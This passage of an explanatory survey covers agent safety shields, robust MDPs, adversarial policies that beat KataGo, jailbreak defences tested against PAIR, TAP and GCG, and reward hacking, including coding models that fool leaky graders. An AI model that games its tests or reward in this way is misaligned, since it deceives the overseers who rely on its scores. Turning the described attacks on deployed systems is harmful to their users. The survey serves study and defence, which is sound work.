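Masking and replacement carry over easily. The shield can hide the payment tool, or replace a risky command with a request for approval. Projection is less promising because, as Krasowski and colleagues note, there may be no sensible way to measure the distance between separate actions. It's unclear, for example, which safe command is closest to "delete this folder".

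The main obstacle is that shields need a model that covers every effect relevant to safety. For a robot near the stairs, physics provides the model. Nobody has a comparable model of what happens after an agent sends an email, changes a setting on a company server or runs a script it has just written. A shield can limit what the script can reach by confining it to an isolated part of the machine, but no general method can predict everything an arbitrary program will do. A shield also can't prove that a paragraph gives away no secrets, or that the user wanted certain files deleted.

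Sequences of commands are even harder to check. An agent might copy a confidential file into a folder it is allowed to use, and a backup program might then publish that folder. Each command would pass its own check. To catch the combination, the shield would need a model of what the backup program does, just as the robot's shield needs a model of the brakes.

Moldovan and Abbeel's rule that an agent should enter only states it can return from may be more useful here than it is for robots, since many actions on a computer can be undone. The shield could move files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them, save emails as drafts instead of sending them, and take a snapshot of a database before any change. It could then let the agent work freely on whatever it can restore and ask a person about the rest. This protects against damage to files much better than against leaks, because restoring a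 snapshot can't take back information that someone has already read.

The agent also needs a safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe, as it is for the robot. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave the database unusable, so even a command to do nothing needs checking.

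## Robustness to changed conditions and to adversaries

A shield depends on a model of what can happen in the environment. The policy behind it does too, because it learned to act under one set of transition probabilities. If the dish robot moves to a home with deep carpet or a dog, the same policy may fail. One remedy is to train the policy for a range of conditions and judge it by its performance in the worst of them.

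### The worst case within a range

In an ordinary MDP, $P$ is a single table of transition probabilities. A *robust MDP* has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible tables instead, called the uncertainty set, and the task is to find the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi,P)$$

Here $J(\pi,P)$ is the average return of $\pi$ when the world follows $P$. The formula describes a game in which the designer picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the table $P$ that gives that policy the lowest average return.

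Suppose the dish robot can carry all the plates in one tall stack or in several small loads. The stack earns a reward of 10 if it arrives and nothing if it falls, while the small loads always earn 7 in total. Engineers estimate that the stack arrives with probability 0.8, but they know only that the true probability is between 0.6 and 0.9. The stack's expected reward is 8 under the estimate, which is better than the small loads, but only 6 in the worst case, so the robust policy carries small loads.

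This is much less pessimistic than Heger's criterion, which is based on the worst single outcome and would value the stack at 0. A robust MDP still averages over outcomes and is pessimistic only about their probabilities.

But if the true probability is 0.8, the robust robot gives up 1 on every job by being cautious. More data can reduce this loss. After 25 trial runs with 80% success, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.16, so the stack might be worth only 6.4. After 100 runs with the same success rate, the margin is about 0.08 and the worst case rises to 7.2, so the robust policy carries the stack.

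### Why the set needs a simple shape

The set of possible tables can have any shape, but for most shapes nobody has a practical way to find the best policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors to show that even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time. For example, a robot might wander between rooms with no choices to make, earning 1 whenever it is in the room with its charger. It can move only through existing doors, and the probabilities of entering each room must add up to 1, as those of leaving it do, which links the probabilities across all the rooms. The return is lowest if the robot can visit every other room exactly once before it returns to its charger. Checking whether the return can fall that low requires checking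 whether such a tour exists, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

The difficulty comes from the condition that links the rooms. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is *rectangular*, so that the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, just as a rectangle allows every combination of two separate ranges. The worst case then splits into many small problems, and an algorithm can solve them with a slightly altered version of the standard equation for the value $V(s)$ of a state:

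$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

Making the set rectangular can discard useful knowledge. One of Grand-Clément's examples can be adapted to the dish robot. Two routes lead to the kitchen and exactly one of them is open, always the same one, but the robot doesn't know which. Each successful trip gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy without memory tosses a coin before every trip and has a worst-case return of about 2.4. A policy that tosses a coin once and remembers the result gets about 4.3. If the designer makes the set rectangular in each state and action, the adversary can close both routes at once, so the worst-case return is 0 whether or not the robot leaves the table.

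The same thing happens on a smaller scale along any chain of risks. Suppose a trip crosses five thresholds, and the robot has an estimated 0.95 probability of getting over each, though the true probability could be as low as 0.90. The estimates give a 77% chance of finishing the trip. A rectangular worst case assumes the probability is 0.90 at all five thresholds, which lowers the chance to 59%. If the probability could be that low at only one threshold, the worst case would be 73%.

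Ou and Bi (2024) note in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that rectangular sets make the problem tractable but have a reputation for excessive caution. One compromise, studied in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), is a set in which the probabilities are related across some of the states but not all. Another, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how often things can go badly in one run. All of these sets still require someone to decide beforehand what could vary and by how much.

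### Disturbances to observations, actions, dynamics and opponents

A robust MDP accounts for uncertainty in the dynamics. A policy can also fail because its sensors give wrong readings, its motors don't carry out its commands, or the people around it change their behavior.

| Disturbance to | What changes | Dish robot |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The state is $s$, but the policy receives $s+\delta$ | Glare makes a glass door look open |
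| Actions | The policy outputs $a$, but the world receives $a+\delta$ | A worn motor turns the left wheel too slowly |
| Dynamics | $P$ becomes $P'$ | Deep carpet drags on the wheels |
| Opponents | Another agent follows a new policy | The dog learns that a nudge at the corner makes the robot drop food |

A disturbed action only changes the probability of each next state, so designers can treat it as a change in dynamics. When an observation is disturbed, the policy no longer has reliable information about which state it is in. Opponents are the hardest to plan for because they will keep doing whatever makes the policy fail, whereas glare on a robot's camera doesn't get worse because the robot handles it badly.

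### Adversarial training and domain randomisation

Exact robust MDP methods need a list of states, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. *Adversarial training* replaces the imaginary adversary with a second network that learns to cause trouble. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, used it to prepare a simulated drone for gusts of wind. The drone's policy has parameters $\phi$ and tries to keep a loss $\mathcal{L}$, based on its distance from a target, as low as possible. The adversary pushes the drone with a force $w_t$ at each step and tries to make the loss as high as possible:

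$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{w_1,\dots,w_H}\;\mathcal{L}(\phi,w_1,\dots,w_H)\quad\text{with}\quad\|w_t\|\le 0.2\,Mg$$

The adversary could push with a force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. Each training round updated the policy four times and then the adversary four times. For the first 50 rounds the adversary could not push, so that the drone could learn to fly. The adversary's maximum force then rose in steps to the limit.

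The second substitute is *domain randomisation*. Engineers vary the simulator's settings at random from run to run, such as friction, weight and lighting, and train the policy to do well on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim D}\left[J(\pi,P)\right]$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws its settings. It is simpler than adversarial training, because there is no second network to train, but the average can hide a bad case. In the plate example, suppose each run draws the stack's chance of arriving evenly from 0.6 to 0.9. The average chance is 0.75, the stack is worth 7.5, and the policy carries it. If the customer's house happens to be one where the chance is 0.6, that was the wrong choice. A policy with memory can partly avoid this by working out from the first few metres what kind of floor it is on, much as the robot with two routes learned from its first trip.

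Domain randomisation gives little weight to rare settings and none to settings nobody thought to vary. Adversarial training concentrates on bad cases, but only those its adversary can find, and a learned adversary may miss the worst one. The drone's adversary could push it but couldn't disable a sensor or stop a rotor. Neither method proves that the policy will stay safe throughout the stated range.

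### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Opponents are a harsh test of these methods. Researchers have studied one case in unusual detail, that of KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its strength depends on how many positions it examines per move, called "visits". By one estimate, it is already superhuman at 64 visits.

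In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that beat the Go program KataGo almost every time. This is surprising because self-play should expose weaknesses in a contest like Go, and an attacker can't tamper with KataGo's input, only place stones or pass.

The adversary's training differed from the usual method in two ways. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching ahead, it also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little, so it trained first against weak early versions and then against stronger ones with more search.

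The first adversary won through what looked like a technicality. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with. The adversary trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule about passing and attacked again.

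The second adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it all at once. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the stones. This *cyclic* attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Even at ten million visits per move, the unpatched program lost 72% of games.

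The adversary beats KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals, but the adversary itself loses to amateurs. Human experts have also learned the attack and won with it. The attack works on other superhuman programs without retraining, so someone can exploit a program without access to its network.

### The defences in Go

KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of the self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. The repaired program defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether it could also resist new adversaries, and tried two defences of their own.

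One defence was to train KataGo against the latest adversary, train a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeat the cycle for nine rounds. In KataGo's training, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The other defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small local patches of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

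The table shows how attacks fared. All except the first were new or retrained for the defence in question.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
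| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Fresh cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Same fresh attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

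In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then take one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a signal that marks such forbidden moves.

Each defence worked against the attacks used to train it. In the arms race, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each new adversary and also beat all the earlier ones. But small changes to the stones inside the ring could still defeat it. Human players hardly notice these changes and find every version equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned many particular rings without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured.

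The attacks also took much less compute than training their targets, less than 5% as much for the fresh attack on the arms-race program and 6% for the gift attack. The vision transformer didn't help much either, since the original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games without retraining. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these weaknesses. A program that trains only against an opponent with its own strength and style of play may never reach a position that exposes a weakness they share.

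The attackers in these tests could practise for as long as they liked against a frozen copy of the program, and a program that kept learning from its defeats would be harder to beat. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for today's programs.

### The same contest elsewhere

*Position* (2025), which is about attacks on machine learning in general, describes a similar cycle in which somebody develops a defence against a particular attack, a new attack breaks it, and another defence follows. A defender has to fix every weakness because an attacker can succeed by exploiting just one.

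*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) applies a similar arms race to language models, training a model together with an attacker model that writes prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when each attack method could adapt to the model it was attacking. Self-RedTeam is an earlier defence, and AdvGame is the new one.

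| Model | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's own attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

The PAIR and TAP attacks generate readable prompts, the kind AdvGame aims to stop, and AdvGame cuts their success rates by about four-fifths or more. GCG searches for strings of characters that need not make sense. A quarter of its attacks still succeed against AdvGame, and the older defence does slightly better. AdvGame is progress, but even a 7% success rate is limited reassurance if an attacker can try again with another prompt.

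If finding weaknesses took less compute, defenders could train against more of them. In Tseng and colleagues' arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which a policy plays badly, without having to train an opponent.

### Safety under new conditions

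Most changes of conditions don't come from an opponent. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues surveyed this problem in 2023 under the name *zero-shot generalisation*, where a policy has to cope with new conditions without further training. They describe the conditions by a context, such as the type of floor, which stays fixed during a run. Some contexts occur in training and others only in testing, and the generalisation gap is the difference in average return:

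$$\text{gap}=J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

A small gap can be misleading, since a policy that fails everywhere has no gap. The formula also measures only reward. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) say in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that research on changed conditions has mostly measured reward too, and has largely neglected whether safety limits still hold.

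Kwon and colleagues tested this in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where a policy recommends insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They trained eight constrained algorithms, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, on one virtual patient per group and tested them on nine others, whose bodies respond differently to insulin. The policies can't observe these differences directly.

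On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met the targets of more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. On the new patients, all seven missed both targets, and their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. PPO-Lagrangian's time in range fell from 85.3% to 75.2%, and its risk index rose from 4.1 to 6.2. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, did slightly better on the new patients than on the training patients, but only because it had kept the training patients in range just 37% of the time.

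The experiment shows that a policy that meets a cost limit in training may not meet it on another patient. Training on a single patient is a severe test, though, and domain randomisation over many virtual patients might have narrowed the gap. The experiment also doesn't show that safety suffers more than ordinary performance, because time in range measures both.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that works without retraining the policy. A learned model estimates how the patient's body responds from their recent readings and forecasts their glucose under several candidate actions. The shield then makes the risky actions less likely. For simulated type 2 patients with an insulin pump, this raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 14 percentage points to 93%. For those without a pump, time in range rose by 4.5 points, but their glucose varied more.

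Kwon and colleagues switched off the shield's forecasting when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because forecasts in that range were so sensitive to noise that they triggered repeated unnecessary corrections. Glucose counts as too low below 70, so the shield does not correct the policy near that limit. A fixed emergency rule takes over below 60.

### Safety on new tasks

A household may also ask its robot to do something new, such as watering the plants. Slutzky and colleagues argue that safety carries over to new tasks less well than skill does, and that better training on the old tasks may not solve this. Their reason is that a small change in the task can change the safest behaviour much more than the most efficient one. If someone moves the table by 10 cm, the shortest route to it shifts by about 10 cm, but the safest route might switch to the other side of the sofa. A learner that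 has seen a few table positions can easily guess the shortest route for a new one, but may well guess the safest route wrong.

Their theory makes this precise for a simple kind of system, in which the next state is a linear function of the state $x_t$, the action $u_t$ and a disturbance $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,\qquad r_t=-x_t^{\top}Qx_t-u_t^{\top}Ru_t$$

The matrix $Q$ is the task: it sets how bad each kind of deviation from zero is. For every $Q$, control theory supplies a best ordinary controller $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$, and a best safe controller $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$ for the worst disturbances of a limited total size. The *Lipschitz constant* of each, written $\mathrm{Lip}$, is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. Functions with a high constant are generally harder to learn from examples. Under some technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues prove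 that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\left(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\right)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how well the matrices line up, and $\|A\|$ is the largest share of a deviation that can survive to the next step without control.

The fraction can be arbitrarily large, but only if $\|A\|$ is small. With the values from one of the paper's experiments, it is about $0.24/\|A\|$, so the safe controller is at least 2.4 times as sensitive to the task when $\|A\|=0.1$. At $\|A\|=0.3$ the fraction is 0.8, and the theorem no longer shows that the safe controller is more sensitive. The theorem is therefore strongest for systems that settle almost immediately on their own, where an ordinary controller has little to do. Across randomly generated systems, though, the safe controller consistently had the higher estimated constant,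 even when the conditions of the proof didn't hold.

Slutzky and colleagues also trained networks to imitate either a safe teacher or an ordinary one, and compared their errors on familiar and new tasks. The drone learned from flights to 30 targets and was tested on 10 others. The office agent, a small Llama language model, learned 24 types of record-keeping task from a GPT-5.2 teacher and was tested on 6 new ones. Its safe teacher followed rules such as warning the user before saving personal data.

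| Learner | Teacher | Error, familiar tasks | Error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |
| Drone | Safe, avoids no-go zones | 0.6 | 145 |
| Drone | Safe, withstands pushes | 0.7 | 194 |
| Drone | Ordinary | 0.3 | 25 |
| Office agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Office agent | Ordinary | 15.8 | 16.9 |

For the office agent, the error is the percentage of actions that differ from the teacher's. For the other agents, it is the squared difference from the teacher's action, relative to the action's size and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 145 therefore means that the drone's commands were typically off by about 12%, compared with 5% under the ordinary teacher. The difference is clear, but smaller in percentage terms than in the raw errors, and it doesn't show how often the drone entered a no-go zone.

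The result for the office agent is harder to interpret. An action counts as correct only if it matches the teacher's text exactly, so a sensible warning in different words counts as an error. Only the safe teacher had to give these warnings, which may explain part of the gap. The student also had to infer the safety rules from examples, whereas a company would normally write them into the agent's instructions. A larger model with written rules might do much better.

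All the students learned by imitation, so the experiments don't directly test policies that learned from reward. Reinforcement learning can also lead to goal misgeneralisation on new tasks, in which a policy keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

### Does robustness improve with scale?

There is some evidence that stronger systems are more robust. If this happened automatically, developers could mostly wait for the problem to go away. More search made KataGo harder to beat. The success rate of the fresh attack on the arms-race program fell from 81% to 4% when the program went from 512 to 4,096 visits. Training an attack that works against more search also takes more compute, because every practice game takes longer. In Çağatan and Zhao's tests, larger language models also did better than smaller ones in the island gridworld.

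There is strong evidence, mostly from Go, against the view that greater capability is enough to make a system robust. KataGo was already far better than any human when it lost to an adversarial program that amateurs can beat. Giving KataGo ten million search visits per move reduced the original attack's win rate but left it well above half. The attack with the larger ring won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against a 2024 network that was stronger than the 2022 one and had been specially trained to resist. The lower win rate is some progress, but it is unclear how much came from the network's greater strength and how much from the extra training.

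These findings are compatible because an opponent can seek out situations that rarely arise in ordinary use. Suppose a policy makes a disastrous mistake in one situation in a million. If a stronger version makes it in only one in a hundred million, ordinary users will encounter it a hundred times less often. But an opponent who knows about the mistake can steer every game towards it, so the improvement may make no difference against that opponent. Scale helps against an opponent only if it removes the mistake or makes it too hard to find.

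KataGo's training was also narrow, since it improved by playing more and more games against itself. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that directly seek a strategy no opponent can exploit, as DeepNash did for the board game Stratego. Such training might reveal the ring attack before an attacker finds it.

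## Rewards and learned goals that differ from what was meant

A policy that copes with changed conditions and hostile opponents can still do something nobody wanted, because its reward or the goal it learned differs from what its designers meant. A *side effect* occurs when the reward leaves out something people care about and the system damages it while pursuing its goal. For example, a robot that carries dirty dishes to the sink might smash a vase on every trip. In *reward hacking*, the system earns the reward in a way that defeats its purpose, as when the robot fills the sink with clean dishes. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right, but the system learns to pursue something that merely coincided with it in training. If every training kitchen had its sink under a window, the robot might carry plates to the nearest window in a house where the sink is somewhere else.

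A better reward would prevent side effects and reward hacking. It wouldn't help with goal misgeneralisation, where the training reward was already correct.

### An example of each

To test for side effects, Leike and colleagues built a gridworld based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the learner can push a box but can't pull it. The visible reward counts only reaching the goal, while a hidden score also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. When Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models in this world, the average hidden scores were between 6.4 and 9.5 points below the visible rewards. Because the penalty is at most 10 points per run, even GPT-5-mini, which had the smallest gap, must have got the box stuck in at least 64% of its runs. Its visible reward was 41 out of about 45, so anyone who saw only that number would have thought it had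 done well.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes reward hacking in Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies up a river. Agents earned reward for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some got a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running.

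Researchers call the reward used in training a *proxy* for the true reward, which measures what people want. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a language model that hacks its proxy rarely fails completely, because its answers still look good to whoever or whatever grades them.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the third failure with CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so moving right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

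This differs from plain incompetence, and Langosco and colleagues make the difference exact. Let $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of the observed behaviour $\tau$ if the policy pursues some reward or other, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability if the policy is an arbitrary rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the policy earns little of the intended reward in the new conditions and, on average,

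$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$$

An agent that bumped into walls once the coin had moved wouldn't meet this definition. The definition concerns only behaviour, so an agent can meet it whether or not its network contains anything like a goal.

The success rate alone can hide the fact that an agent has learned the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment in which the trained agent picked up a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent did so in 55.50%, because a character that runs through the level often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

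In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins only in the last fifth of the level. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

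In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and were then offered a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, because training had not settled whether the goal was "yellow" or "line".

### Why stronger learners exploit a bad reward more

A flawed reward often does little harm while the learner is weak, because doing the job is usually the easiest way to earn reward. The reward and the quality of the work then rise together. A learner that can search through more policies is more likely to find one that scores well without doing the job. Designers can't easily rule this out. Joar Skalse and colleagues found in 2022 that a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward (recounted in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*).

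Pan and colleagues tested the effect of capability using nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetes patient and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the road. For each reward, the researchers varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

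| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell as networks grew | Abrupt fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed near the merge only | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
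| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, the policy controls cars that have to merge onto a busy motorway. The designers want short commutes but reward a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but networks above a certain size stopped their own cars on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway are travelling at 100 km/h, and a merging car would slow everyone to 90. If that car stays stopped, the average speed of all 21 is about 95, so the policy gets a higher reward even though the car's passengers never arrive. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden switch a *phase transition*, and the results from smaller networks gave little warning of it.

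Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In Riverraid, larger networks had not exploited one proxy, but with longer training on it the true reward rose for a while and then fell. Finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic environment, and more testing for infections lowered it slightly in the epidemic environment.

The traffic failures are clear, but the epidemic and diabetes failures are debatable. In the epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political backlash from acting before people see a threat. In the diabetes simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure because the true reward was based on the cost to a patient with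 little money. Many doctors would prefer the larger network's treatment.

Only one of the proxy rewards that Pan and colleagues checked was negatively correlated with the true reward, and hacking also occurred where the correlation was strongly positive. So a designer can't show that a reward is safe by checking that it agrees with the true goal on ordinary behaviour. The researchers put the flaws in on purpose, so their count of five failures in nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards go wrong.

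### A curve for over-optimisation

With language models, the decline can be gradual enough to fit a formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of a model's answers changes as it is optimised more strongly for a learned reward model's score. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices. The researchers then trained a language model on a small reward model's score and tracked the large one's score as the "true" reward.

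They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where its slope is zero:

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right),\qquad R(d^*)=\beta\,d^*$$

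The true reward falls back to its starting value at $d=\exp(\alpha/\beta)$. This distance is always about 2.7 times the distance at the peak, and the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. The table shows three illustrative cases with $\alpha=1$, using values that are not Gao and colleagues' own. The reward is in standard deviations of the large model's scores.

| $\beta$ | $d^*$ | KL at the peak | True reward at the peak | KL where all gains are gone |
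|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 |

Reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 nearly triples the divergence at which training should stop. A developer who slightly underestimates $\beta$ could stop much too late, and couldn't detect the mistake from the small reward model's score, because it keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ fell steadily as the small reward models got bigger, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. They attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of typical answers, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

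They found a similar decline when they skipped the training and let a small reward model pick the best of many answers. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The small model picked "A sponge" from ten answers and an answer about a tornado from a hundred. Its score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the large model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. When given 30,000 answers, the small model picked one about a pothole, which the large model rated slightly above the sponge. Results from a single question are noisy, but the pothole's rating shows that the large model's score, used as the "true" reward in this experiment, was itself only an estimate.

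Gao and colleagues also tried a policy five times as large, and its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that larger networks exploited flaws more. But two policy sizes are weak evidence, and the 2022 models couldn't deliberately manipulate a reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that their curve might not hold for models that could.

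Some developers now train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits results from these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. It measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in true reward and may have made it worse, so length is probably just one of many features a model can exploit.

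Aouad and colleagues added the effect of the amount of data. In their theory, the improvement in true reward that $M$ comparisons can support is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of those answers relevant to a given question. The formula suggests setting $K$ near $\log(pM)$, since a smaller $K$ wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

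Experiments by Aouad and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, support this slow growth. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the best achievable reward far better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain. The experiments reweighted or selected a fixed model's answers instead of training a policy, and they used no human judgements.

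### Models that cheat on coding tests

A program that grades a language model's answers checks only what its programmers specified, and a model that writes code may be able to interfere with the grading.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) measures reward hacking with two graders. A leaky grader, which a model can fool, supplies the reward, and a strict one only audits the results. If a model passes 80% of tasks with the leaky grader and 50% with the strict one, it has fooled the leaky grader on at least 30%. The experiment follows a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined reward hacking in production training. A model can learn how the grader works from its instructions or from documents used earlier in training. The second route is realistic because the text used before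 reward training includes a great deal about software testing.

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of test may also cheat elsewhere. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that such models also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, and on harder problems from the website LeetCode. The rates were lower on LeetCode, but the paper's explanation is that cheating successfully is harder there, so the lower rates may not reflect a weaker tendency to cheat.

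*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether *character training*, which teaches a model to hold to stated rules or values, prevents reward hacking. It trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and character-trained versions of it on coding tasks with hackable rewards. It then gave them tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. Character training did not prevent the hacking. This is a hard test for character training because the models were directly rewarded for cheating, but developers who don't know about a flaw in their grader create the same conditions by accident.

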